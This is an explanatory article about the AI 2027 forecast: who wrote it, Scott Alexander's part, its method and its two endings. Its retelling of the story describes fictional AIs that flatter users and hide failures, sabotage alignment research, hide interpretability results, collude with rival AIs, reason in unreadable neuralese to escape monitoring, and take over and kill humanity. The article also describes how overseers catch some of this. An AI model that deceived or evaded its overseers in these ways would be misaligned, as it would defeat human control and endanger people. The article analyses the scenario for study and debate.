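# Writing and Defending AI 2027: Scott Alexander's Part, the Two Endings and the Dispute over the Forecast

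## What AI 2027 is and who made it

AI 2027 is a forecast of the near future of artificial intelligence, written as a story with dated sections. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it on a dedicated website on 3 April 2025. The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants, moves forward a few months at a time and then month by month, and reaches superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In late 2027 it splits into two endings, the race ending and the slowdown ending. Five research supplements support the forecast, covering compute (the computing power AI companies will have), timelines (when AI will take over coding), takeoff (how fast progress runs after that), the goals AIs might acquire in training, and the security of AI companies against theft.

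Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted in *AI 2027* that superhuman AI would have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. They wrote that very few people had tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superhuman AI, and they wanted to fill that gap with concrete detail that others could dispute. Within weeks, almost a million people had visited the site and 166,000 had watched a launch interview, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*.

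### From a blog post to a nonprofit

The scenario is the sequel to *What 2026 looks like*, a blog post Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021. Kokotajlo was a former philosophy PhD student then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, an AI safety research nonprofit. He wrote an imaginary history of 2022, then one of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued year by year to 2026. He argued that most authors start from an ending and arrange the story to get there, whereas real events unfold from past to future and aren't arranged to make a point. He admitted to making up many of the details and expected the world to diverge from them quickly. He added that anyone who later held the errors against him should produce their own vignette, written in 2021, that was just as detailed and more accurate.

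He also promised to continue past 2026, but he published no continuation for more than three years. Kokotajlo wrote that he "chickened out", in an introduction reproduced by Manuel, a poster on the Effective Altruism Forum. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post, and that as an employee he could not speculate freely in public. Both explanations may well be true. The essay held up well enough to establish his reputation as a forecaster.

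Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022. He worked on governance there and wrote detailed internal reports on how the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely a machine with human-level abilities in all areas) might unfold. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that he quit in April 2024. His biography on the AI Futures Project's blog says he left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left, although about $2 million of equity was at stake, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024). He also joined other current and former employees of AI companies in a public letter asking for a "right to warn" about the technology. In August 2024 he told Goldman that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were left.

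The forecast comes from Kokotajlo, who had worked inside a leading company and left it alarmed. In 2024 he told a New York Times journalist that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. The journalist repeated the figure in a launch-week article, syndicated as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Alexander says work on the sequel began in the summer of 2024, and an encyclopedia entry on the AI Futures Project dates the organisation's founding to October of that year.

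### The team, and the blogger

Kokotajlo first teamed up with Eli Lifland, a forecaster of AI capabilities who at the time ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen focused on the goals and real-world effects of AI agents. He had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Romeo Dean, who was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard, forecast the production and use of AI chips. Jonas Vollmer ran communications and operations. He also helped manage Macroscopic Ventures, a fund that had invested early in the AI company Anthropic.

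Scott Alexander joined as a part-time volunteer. The four researchers wrote the content and he rewrote it in a livelier style, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. The New York Times reported that the group worked on its predictions for nearly a year before bringing in a writer, but Alexander says he started in October 2024, six months before publication. The project is funded by donations, mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. As of December 2026, Larsen and Lifland lead research at the AI Futures Project, and Vollmer is no longer on its team.

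Alexander is the pen name of a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area who has blogged since 2013, first at Slate Star Codex and since January 2021 at Astral Codex Ten. He writes about science, medicine, philosophy, politics and the future. The blog has about 125,000 subscribers, according to Slime Mold Time Mold's *Meet the Meetups Czar*, and its readers hold regular meetups in about two hundred cities. In a 2026 Harper's Magazine article quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Slate Star Codex*, Sam Kriss counted "some extremely powerful figures in Silicon Valley" among the fans.

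Alexander's audience was unusually well placed for a forecast about what a handful of AI companies might do. He said openly that he hoped his "celebrity" would get people to listen to Kokotajlo, and compared their joint appearance on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast to an aid expert discussing a famine alongside a concerned Hollywood actor.

### What the forecast measures

The story's dates rely on a measurement by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR determines how long software tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. This length is called the AI's time horizon. An AI that completes half of the tasks that take a person one hour has a 50% time horizon of one hour, and its 80% horizon will be shorter. *AI 2027* uses METR's finding that the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months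 from 2024 on. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one. *AI 2027* estimates that if the doubling time kept shrinking, AIs could by March 2027 complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability.

At about that point the story reaches its first big milestone, the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In the sequence Kokotajlo drew on a whiteboard for the New York Times, the superhuman coder arrives in early 2027. A superhuman AI researcher, which can also direct teams of AI coders and make discoveries, follows by the middle of the year, then a superintelligent AI researcher in late 2027 or early 2028, and general superintelligence soon after.

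These steps come so close together because each AI speeds up the research that produces the next, a process called an intelligence explosion. AI 2027 tracks it with a research speed-up, which it calls the "AI R&D progress multiplier". A speed-up of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress in one week with its AIs as it would in a week and a half without them. The figure covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 takes to be about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its ordinary pace, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithms makes overall progress about five times faster.

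If the cost of training a given model had been halving every year, a speed-up of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days. In the authors' example, this might happen only five to ten times before diminishing returns and physical limits stopped it. AI research would reach in weeks the limits that human research would have reached in five to ten years, so a speed-up of 100 does not mean a hundredfold improvement every year.

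### The story up to October 2027

The central company is OpenBrain, a fictional composite of the leading American laboratories, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In late 2025 it is building the largest datacenters in the world. It focuses on AIs that are good at AI research, and the first result is Agent-1. By early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without Agent-1. China, which has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, responds in mid-2026 by bringing its best researchers into a state-backed collective around one company, DeepCent. By the end of that year the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

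In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which trains more or less continuously and triples the pace of algorithmic research. The safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably copy itself to outside servers and survive there if it escaped, and the company keeps it in-house. In February Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. The White House ties OpenBrain more closely to the military and intelligence agencies and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.

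Two breakthroughs in March lead to Agent-3. The first lets the AI reason in neuralese, internal number vectors that people cannot read, whereas earlier models had to write out their thoughts in words. AI 2027 predicts this change because a written token carries about 17 bits, and a vector could carry over a thousand times more. The second is a training method in which OpenBrain uses a lot of computing power to get better answers from a model, trains a new version to reach the same answers with less, and repeats the process.

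Agent-3 is the superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. These copies speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because experiments still need chips and coding is only part of research. The later gains come as the AIs learn the other parts of research, including judging which experiments are worth running.

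| Date in the story | OpenBrain's leading AI | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to add. In July the company announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini, to the public. In August the White House, now treating AI as an arms race, draws up plans to seize the datacenters of trailing American companies if the lead shrinks.

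All this time, OpenBrain has trained its models on a written specification of how they should behave, but its safety team has been unable to look inside them and check whether the training gave them the intended goals. Agent-3 flatters users and hides failures. It does this less often as training continues, which could mean either that it has become more honest or that it has become better at lying.

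The problem becomes acute in September with Agent-4. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and could reward honesty only where someone could verify the answer. Agent-4 is therefore misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended. It is intent on advancing AI research and increasing its own influence, and it treats the company's rules as an annoyance. OpenBrain has Agent-4 designing its successor, Agent-5. Rather than try to escape, Agent-4 plans to make the new system loyal to itself.

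OpenBrain more or less catches it. When Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, adds random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some alignment research, as though they had been using some of their ability to sabotage that research. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and AI takeover. But the probes are prone to false alarms, and each anomaly has an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, the public is furious, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company's leadership. The committee has to decide whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4.

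### Why 2027

The year in the title was the authors' mode, the year they considered most likely. Their medians, the dates with half of the probability on each side, fell later, as happens when a distribution has a long late tail. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 45% over the decades after that. The mode is 2027, but the chances add up to only 23% by the end of 2027 and 47% by the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2030. This forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still think the event probably won't happen by the end of it.

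In its reply to early reactions, the AI Futures Project explained where such a tail comes from. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, none is likely enough to belong in a story made of likely events. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 66%, and any of them would make the date later.

Astral Codex Ten told readers at launch that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing. The others, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept the dates because Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely single year, and because changing them would have been annoying. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as something like an "80th percentile fast scenario", but the team called the speed of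 events within 2027 roughly their median guess, though they thought a pace up to about five times slower or faster was plausible.

A footnote to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* described the scenario as "something like our mode". The year in the title makes this easy to miss, and Kokotajlo himself did not always distinguish the mode from the median. In a launch-week article in The Star, he predicted AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario's introduction, "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians had been somewhat later.

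## Drafting the story and Alexander's share of it

Eli Lifland wrote the first draft of AI 2027 in early 2024, with a little help from Kokotajlo. He described the work to Daniel Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI research podcast AXRP published in August 2026. His date is earlier than the summer start that Alexander gave and close to Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI that April. Larsen joined around the middle of the year, and the group took another nine months to finish. Many features of the first draft survived, but Lifland thinks the published version is much better written.

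### Writing forwards, twice

The team wrote what would happen up to mid-2025, took that as given, wrote the next period, and carried on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the result and did it all again. *AI 2027* says they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, and that they added the more hopeful branch only after finishing the first one.

Kokotajlo had used the same method in 2021. In Patel's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, the podcast released with the scenario, he explained that his 2021 post originally went past 2026. In the 2027 chapter, AI was starting to automate AI research, and there was so much uncertainty that he deleted the chapter and published the rest. AI 2027 had to cover the period he had cut.

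Writing forwards makes it hard to skip an awkward step, because each period has to begin where the last one stopped. It also carries early mistakes into everything that follows. A second pass gives the authors a chance to catch them, although knowing where the story went the first time probably has some influence.

The team developed the research supplements alongside the story, which drew on some much more than others. Lifland told Filan that the team did much of the compute forecast early and more or less copied it into the story. For the AI's goals, they listed hypotheses, put the most likely one in the story, and turned the list into a supplement. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. The takeoff work helped them space out the milestones between automated coding and superintelligence, but otherwise these two supplements mainly explained what the authors already thought.

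### Exercises and reviewers

The team also tested the story with tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments and decide what to do as events unfold. An exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, according to the AI Futures Project. It begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the AI's weights and is running its own copy. The organisers chose this moment because it was the last point that felt to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, they expected governments to consider extreme moves.

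Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence. Every game has cyberattacks, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have escalated to a world war. In some games, the governments do very little and the leading company ends up with the power.

The project's website gives different counts of the exercises and of the people who reviewed the text. The front page lists approximately 25 exercises and feedback from over 100 people. The About page lists "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of participants and says hundreds of people reviewed the text, but further down it lists over 30 runs of the exercise. Some of the differences may be due to the pages being updated at different times, and the team may have run some exercises too late to affect the story. At 8 to 14 players each,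 25 exercises have places for 200 to 350 people and a dozen for only about 100 to 170, so the front page's count of exercises fits better with "hundreds" of participants.

The exercises show how informed people behave once they accept the starting position, and the authors say the exercises forced much more concrete thinking than ordinary discussions do. But every game starts with a superhuman coder in the spring of 2027, so the exercises provide no evidence about whether one will exist by then.

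About 80 reviewers agreed to have their names on the site. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about language models, so the team did not only ask its friends. The timelines model got much less review than the scenario, and Lifland later estimated that it had received about 5% as much effort. The team sent the timelines write-up to everyone who got the later drafts of the story, but Lifland thought almost none of them had looked at it. A few professional forecasters did review it, but the team mainly wanted their estimates of the inputs and didn't specifically ask whether the model made sense.

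### What Alexander wrote

Alexander told Patel that the team asked him to help with the writing. He already admired several of them, and he believed Kokotajlo was honest because Kokotajlo had been willing to lose millions of dollars to speak freely. He had also long wanted to do something about AI besides blogging about it. When he first saw the scenario, it was a "giant, giant spreadsheet" that nobody had written up as prose.

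Lifland's account and the credits on the site divide the work as follows.

| Person | Part in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Overall vision and much of the high-level narrative; worked on all parts |
| Lifland | First draft; worked on all parts; later the timelines and takeoff forecasts |
| Larsen | Worked on all parts; much of the drafting near the end |
| Dean (part-time) | Compute and security forecasts, and the passages that use them |
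| Alexander (part-time volunteer) | Rewrote a few drafts, including the final one |
| Vollmer | Feedback; helped with the exercises and the website |

Alexander spent substantially less time on the project than any of the four researchers, but Lifland considers him "probably a very large contributor to the success", because each rewrite made the story much more engaging.

Alexander claimed less for himself, writing in his launch post on Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't take credit for the forecast, "or even for the lion's share of the writing and publicity". This is hard to reconcile with Lifland's statement that Alexander rewrote the final draft, unless the "writing" includes the footnotes, explanatory boxes and supplements, which together are much longer than the story. His co-authors joked that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours", which is the site's only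 guide to who wrote which sentences.

Scott Alexander wrote much of the prose of AI 2027, but four other people had been working out the plot for months before he arrived. One of the forecast's best-known critics introduced it as a short story "penned by Scott Alexander", which is misleading about the plot. This affects how seriously to take the story, because a popular blogger's idea of what might happen in 2027 would deserve less weight than that of people who forecast AI for a living, one of whom had recently worked at OpenAI.

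Another critic argued that rewriting the story to be more entertaining filled it with techno-thriller material about the race with China, which drowned out the message about safety. This is a reasonable complaint about how the finished story reads. Alexander may have made the race more exciting, but it was in the scenario before he rewrote anything. He told Patel that reading the early version made him see why people worried so much about an arms race with China.

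Alexander's role also grew after publication. In a later post on Astral Codex Ten, he said he had been helping with the AI Futures Project's blog and would probably move most of his AI writing there for a while. He had written or co-written posts there on METR's time horizons, why the team expected America to stay ahead of China, and the reactions to AI 2027. So some of the early replies to critics published under the project's name are partly or wholly his.

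### One path, told in detail

The team chose to follow a single path rather than give a spread of outcomes with a probability for each, as forecasters usually do. Explaining the choice to Patel, Alexander said that the heads of AI companies were saying AGI was a few years away, which sounded crazy to people who knew only chatbots. He wanted to supply the "transitional fossils", the steps between the chatbots of 2025 and the superintelligence of 2028, and to make the ending "feel earned". He said this was easier than being right, and he thought such forecasts usually ended in total humiliation.

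Lifland described a trade-off between detail and plausibility. A vague forecast is more likely to be true, but it gives other people little to argue with. On the big questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved, the team tried to write what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. Lifland's main example is the goals of Agent-4, which ends up wanting things like knowledge, influence and its own survival for their own sake. These are useful for almost any purpose, so an AI might first pursue them as a means and then come to value them as ends. Lifland recalled, though he wasn't sure of the figure, that the team gave this outcome maybe a 10% or 20% chance.

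Suppose that a story takes ten turns, and that each has an 80% chance of happening given everything before it. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If the story must also get the AI's goals right, and the chance of that is 15%, the total drops to 1.6%. This doesn't assume that the turns are independent, because each probability already takes the earlier turns as given. AI 2027 has far more than ten turns, so the chance of the whole story coming true is close to zero, and would be even if the best forecasters in the world had written it.

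The broad claims can still be true despite this. Suppose an AI might acquire at most one of five sets of goals against its makers' wishes, with probabilities of 15%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Each is unlikely, but the chance that it acquires one of them is 60%. A storyteller has to choose one. If the choice is wrong, the AI may still have goals nobody intended, and much of the later plot might go the same way.

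Always choosing the most likely event would make the story too normal. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, the best guess for every month is that it won't. But the chance of getting through all 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 without such an event is only about 37%. Lifland used the 3% figure to make this point to Filan. He thinks the team probably should have included more strange events, though he also saw that critics could pick out any one of them and call it absurd.

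The authors used the fictional companies OpenBrain and DeepCent to avoid singling out any real American or Chinese company, though some readers took OpenBrain for OpenAI anyway. They published on a dedicated website partly to have what Kokotajlo called "cool gadgets and widgets". A panel beside the text updates as the reader scrolls. When the story reaches the end of 2026, the panel shows OpenBrain with annual revenue of $35 billion and a power requirement of 6 gigawatts.

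Much of the hedging is in footnotes and expandable boxes, so somebody who reads only the main text could easily miss it. In one box, the authors explain that the forecast through 2026 relies heavily on extending existing trends, and that later years are much less predictable. In another, at the point where the AIs have overtaken the best humans in most fields, they compare their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Yet the story becomes more detailed as the authors' confidence falls, moving from periods of several months to single months.

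A scenario can be useful even if nobody expects it to come true. Writers have to face questions they could avoid in an abstract argument, and readers can point to the month where they think it goes wrong. The AI Futures Project offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Alexander said he wanted something detailed enough that people would call it totally wrong "and write their own thing". Lunt quoted this remark in *My AI Predictions for 2027* and published rival predictions, because the team's seemed "way off" and gloating at Christmas 2027 wouldn't count without a public record. But Lifland told Filan he was disappointed by how little high-quality work had built on AI 2027, given how much attention it received. The alternative scenarios people submitted were less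 exciting than the team had hoped.

### Keeping 2027

The year came from Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was 2027 when the work began in early 2024. As Lifland explained it to Filan, Kokotajlo thought AIs were already very good at most things apart from long tasks, where they have to make plans, notice their mistakes and keep going. He thought companies had done little training aimed at this skill, and that scaling up that training by a few orders of magnitude might be enough. On every benchmark he could find, AIs would also reach the top score by the end of 2027 if the trend continued. METR's time-horizon trend later became the main support for the date, but it played no part in the choice because METR had not yet published its measurements.

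By launch, further modelling and new evidence had moved Kokotajlo's median to 2028. Lifland's median for AGI was about 2031, earlier than the mid-2030s date he had held a year before. The team considered setting the whole story a year later. They could change the compute figures easily, but changing the dates or the speed of the takeoff meant a lot of rewriting, and Kokotajlo thought the delay wouldn't really change the story's implications. He still regarded 2027 as the most likely year, so the team kept it. Alexander also gave Patel a reason for the title that doesn't depend on anyone's median, which is that 2027 is the year in the story when AI's help with AI research starts to produce results.

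Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and described the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a 20% chance of things going at least that fast. This is compatible with 2027 being the likeliest year, but it doesn't quite fit Kokotajlo's forecast. If his median was in 2028, he gave the intelligence explosion at least a 50% chance of happening by the end of that year. If 2027 was his likeliest year, at least half of that 50% must have fallen before 2028, so he put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 25% or more. The "80th percentile" was a compromise for a team whose members disagreed, or perhaps just Alexander's own view.

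Keeping the year was defensible, and AI 2027 disclosed the decision in its first footnote. Putting the year in the title was riskier. Lifland said the name made people focus on the date more than the team had anticipated, and that some were annoyed to learn it wasn't the team's median forecast.

### Did the story oversell the research?

The most common complaint about AI 2027 as a piece of persuasion is that the story and the research each made the other seem more credible than it deserved. A reader follows a gripping plot with figures changing beside it, finds nearly 200 pages of supporting material, and concludes that the research produced the plot. The front page encourages this conclusion by describing the scenario as "informed by trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI, and previous forecasting successes". Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten said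 it improved on earlier scenarios in its "ability to show receipts" and directed readers to the research section. He also hoped it would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", which is a goal of persuasion as well as forecasting.

On its site, *AI 2027* answers with an analogy to wargaming. It calls its project "an impossible task", like predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027, but still worth attempting, just as it is worth the US military's time to game out a war over Taiwan. I think the comparison works for the detail, because officers who play through an invasion learn something even if no real invasion would go that way. The analogy can't support the date, though, because those officers don't usually tell the public which year an invasion is most likely, or say that their goal is "predictive accuracy", as *AI 2027* does.

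Oliver Habryka, who helped build the website, offered a different defence when the timelines model was criticised in 2025. He argued that the story had never come from the model, which was more like a rough calculation a writer does halfway through an essay to check that an idea isn't crazy. He wondered whether the team should have left out the supplements altogether. He also said the story had been reviewed more than any other big writing project he had seen, with technical comments on many drafts before any publicity began. His opponent in the exchange remained suspicious of emotionally gripping storytelling, because it works as well for false claims as for true ones. Another participant said that most of the people outside AI research they had talked to about AI 2027 were extremely surprised to learn that the models hadn't generated the story.

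Kokotajlo then checked his memory against Lifland's and replied that Habryka was somewhat right but understated the role of the research. He said the compute figures had gone straight into the scenario, and the work on goals had determined which goals the AIs had in it. The early date was based on his own median, supported by a crude version of the later timelines model. He said they would have rewritten the story if the finished model had made 2027 look implausible.

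This is a believable account of how people make forecasts, and it clears the team of inventing a model to decorate a story. The presentation is still open to criticism. The timelines research could have overturned the date, but the date didn't come from that research, and few reviewers had examined it. Kokotajlo's judgement and record were a better reason to trust the date than the amount of supporting research.

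Lifland conceded part of this. He accepted that the team hadn't prominently explained how much the timelines forecast depended on inputs they had chosen by intuition, and that people could take it the wrong way when Alexander and others pointed to the research's length. He was reluctant to add a disclaimer because he feared many readers would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative, though he admitted this might be motivated reasoning. The dilemma was real, but if readers would have dismissed the forecast once they knew how the team chose the inputs, some of its influence depended on their not knowing.

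## Writing two endings

The first complete version of AI 2027 had one ending, in which humanity goes extinct. The team then kept the story up to October 2027 and wrote, over several drafts, a second branch in which humans stay in control. Readers of the website now reach the heading "Choose Your Ending" at the committee's decision about Agent-4.

The two endings answer different questions and shouldn't be read as equally likely outcomes. The race ending is what the authors thought would happen. For the slowdown ending, they assumed that humans remain in control and asked how that would most likely happen. The main text gives no odds for either. AI 2027 calls the slowdown ending a best guess about how people could "successfully muddle through" with luck, rude awakenings and virtuous people winning power struggles, and says that it makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions". Kokotajlo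 was no more optimistic by 2026. He told Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that humans would more likely than not lose control of AI under current race conditions.

AI 2027 doesn't recommend either course. Its authors think slowing down is the better choice at the branching point, but they reject many of the decisions that follow it. They also said that many people, "most notably Anthropic and OpenAI", seemed to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and asked them to write ten pages on what success would look like.

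### The committee's vote

Tests on "model organisms" strengthen the safety team's case against Agent-4, which also includes the noise experiment and the alarming probes. Model organisms are AIs that the team deliberately trained to be misaligned so that it could test its methods on them. The tests show that if a model were scheming against the company, its goals would survive the usual safety training and nobody could tell, but they don't show that Agent-4 is scheming.

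The other side replies that even a misaligned Agent-4 couldn't do much harm on secure servers with Agent-3 watching it. But Agent-4 is much smarter than Agent-3 and already runs the company's cybersecurity. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which research continues at almost full speed with some extra safety training and better monitoring.

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings. In one, the majority votes to keep using Agent-4 inside the company, and humanity goes extinct. In the other, public pressure and the members' own fears lead two of them to change sides, so the majority votes to slow down, and humanity survives.

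### The race ending

OpenBrain changes Agent-4's written specification and retrains it a little, which removes the warning signs but doesn't fix the problem. When Agent-4 designs Agent-5, it has the same difficulty its makers had in getting a smarter successor to want the right things. It has 300,000 copies working on this, thinking at 60 times human speed. It can't decide which of its own jumbled drives are its real goals, so it builds Agent-5 around one aim, making the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves the details for later.

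In November 2027, Agent-4 works out how its own network functions and rewrites much of it as readable but very long computer code. The result is Agent-5. OpenBrain still has older models monitoring everything, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5. China is three months behind, and its leader, frightened by an argument that AI is misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop when it is winning, and the race continues.

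By December, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. It gains influence by giving excellent advice and quietly trading favours. AI 2027 deliberately keeps its powers of persuasion modest here, and says the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In the story, December is also probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

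In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. People lose their jobs, but the economy is growing so fast that governments can afford to be generous. DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese AI, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two agree to support each other against the humans, and each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments set up special economic zones, where AIs direct factory construction without the usual regulations. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

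The two countries sign a peace treaty in 2029 and agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but it is actually a compromise between the two misaligned AIs. For a while, there are cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income for everyone. Then the robot economy runs out of room. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits for them to infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. Consensus-1 keeps scans of the victims' brains and breeds human-like creatures that sit in imitation offices all day and approve of its work.

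### The slowdown ending

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain locks the memory bank that copies of Agent-4 use to share their thoughts, so the copies have to write to each other in English. The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which quintuples its expertise. The researchers isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its earlier research. The copies can all claim that the work is too complicated for humans, but they can't agree on the details of a false story, so they contradict each other. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had mostly solved the problem of reading an AI's internal workings and had hidden the solution so that it could align the next AI to itself, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down on this evidence.

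OpenBrain goes back to Agent-3 and uses it to build Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in English. As a result, it loses its lead over China. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the five trailing American AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's share. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war to get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but reach no agreement.

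In the hopeful ending, OpenBrain has Safer-2 by January 2028, Safer-3 by February and the superintelligent Safer-4 by April. The last step is still frightening. AIs do most of the work on Safer-4's safety case and tests, and some of the human researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind.

DeepCent had picked a quick alignment method that didn't hurt performance, and DeepCent-2 is misaligned. In July it secretly offers to betray China. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 divide the resources of space, with most going to Safer-4 and its American partners. They also write a decoy treaty for the public, and both countries begin installing chips that can run only Consensus-1, which in this ending enforces both the public treaty and the secret one. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. The Vice President wins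 the November election. Around 2030, protests in China turn into a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years, and countries begin to join a world government that the United States obviously controls.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | Committee votes 6–4 to slow down |
| OpenBrain's next AIs | Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 | Safer-1 to Safer-4, the later ones aligned |
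| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| China | America refuses a pause; AIs arrange a sham treaty in 2029 | Talks fail in December 2027; AIs arrange a treaty in July 2028 |
| Economy | Explosive growth, then factories displace people | Explosive growth, basic income and great inequality |
| Who holds power | Consensus-1 | A committee of executives and officials, perhaps later the public |
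| Humanity | Extinct in 2030 | Survives and settles space |

In the slowdown ending, the committee replaces a dangerous AI with a safer one and carries on racing. The slowdown postpones superintelligence by about four months but doesn't slow the economy. Planners in this branch expect to be making a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, half a year earlier than in the race ending.

Alexander had doubts about the pace of this industrial boom. He compared it to Ford's Willow Run factory, which was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government first asked for it. The scenario assumes that superintelligences could manage a similar conversion in one year. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten five days after the scenario, he admitted that he had only "vague heuristics" to set against the forecasters' research.

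### English or neuralese

In the same post, Alexander wrote that the pivotal difference between the endings was how the AIs think and talk to one another. With neuralese, copies of an AI can send each other whole states of mind, and their overseers can no longer read their messages or their reasoning. In Alexander's example, nobody would notice one AI asking another whether they should kill all the humans. He hoped that researchers deciding whether to adopt neuralese would remember it as the decision "that doomed humanity in that AI 2027 thing".

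In his summary, the companies in the surviving branch decide to "stick with English". In the scenario itself, OpenBrain adopts neuralese in March 2027, well before the endings split, and has to drop it afterwards. Dropping it slows research considerably. Agent-4 made research 70 times faster, but Safer-1 makes it only 20 times faster, so a year's worth of ordinary progress in algorithms takes about 18 days instead of five.

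OpenBrain accepts the loss because it can use Safer-1 without trusting it. Safer-1 is still misaligned, since its training has barely changed, but it can't plot for long without writing the plot down. The researchers can also read its thoughts to see what their training has done. They can then try a new training method, compare the resulting AI's thoughts with the goals they intended, and try again. With neuralese they could see only whether the AI behaved well, and a scheming AI would behave well too. Repeating this process leads them to Safer-2, which is readable and aligned.

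The method works only if the written thoughts are honest. OpenBrain therefore avoids rewarding Safer-1 for thoughts that look nice, which could teach it to write innocent ones and do its real thinking some other way. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI's Max Harms pointed out that if the researchers keep changing the training until they get an AI whose thoughts seem safe, they are still selecting for AIs that seem safe. This pressure is weaker than that of direct training, but it pushes in the same direction, and the story relies on a few months of it.

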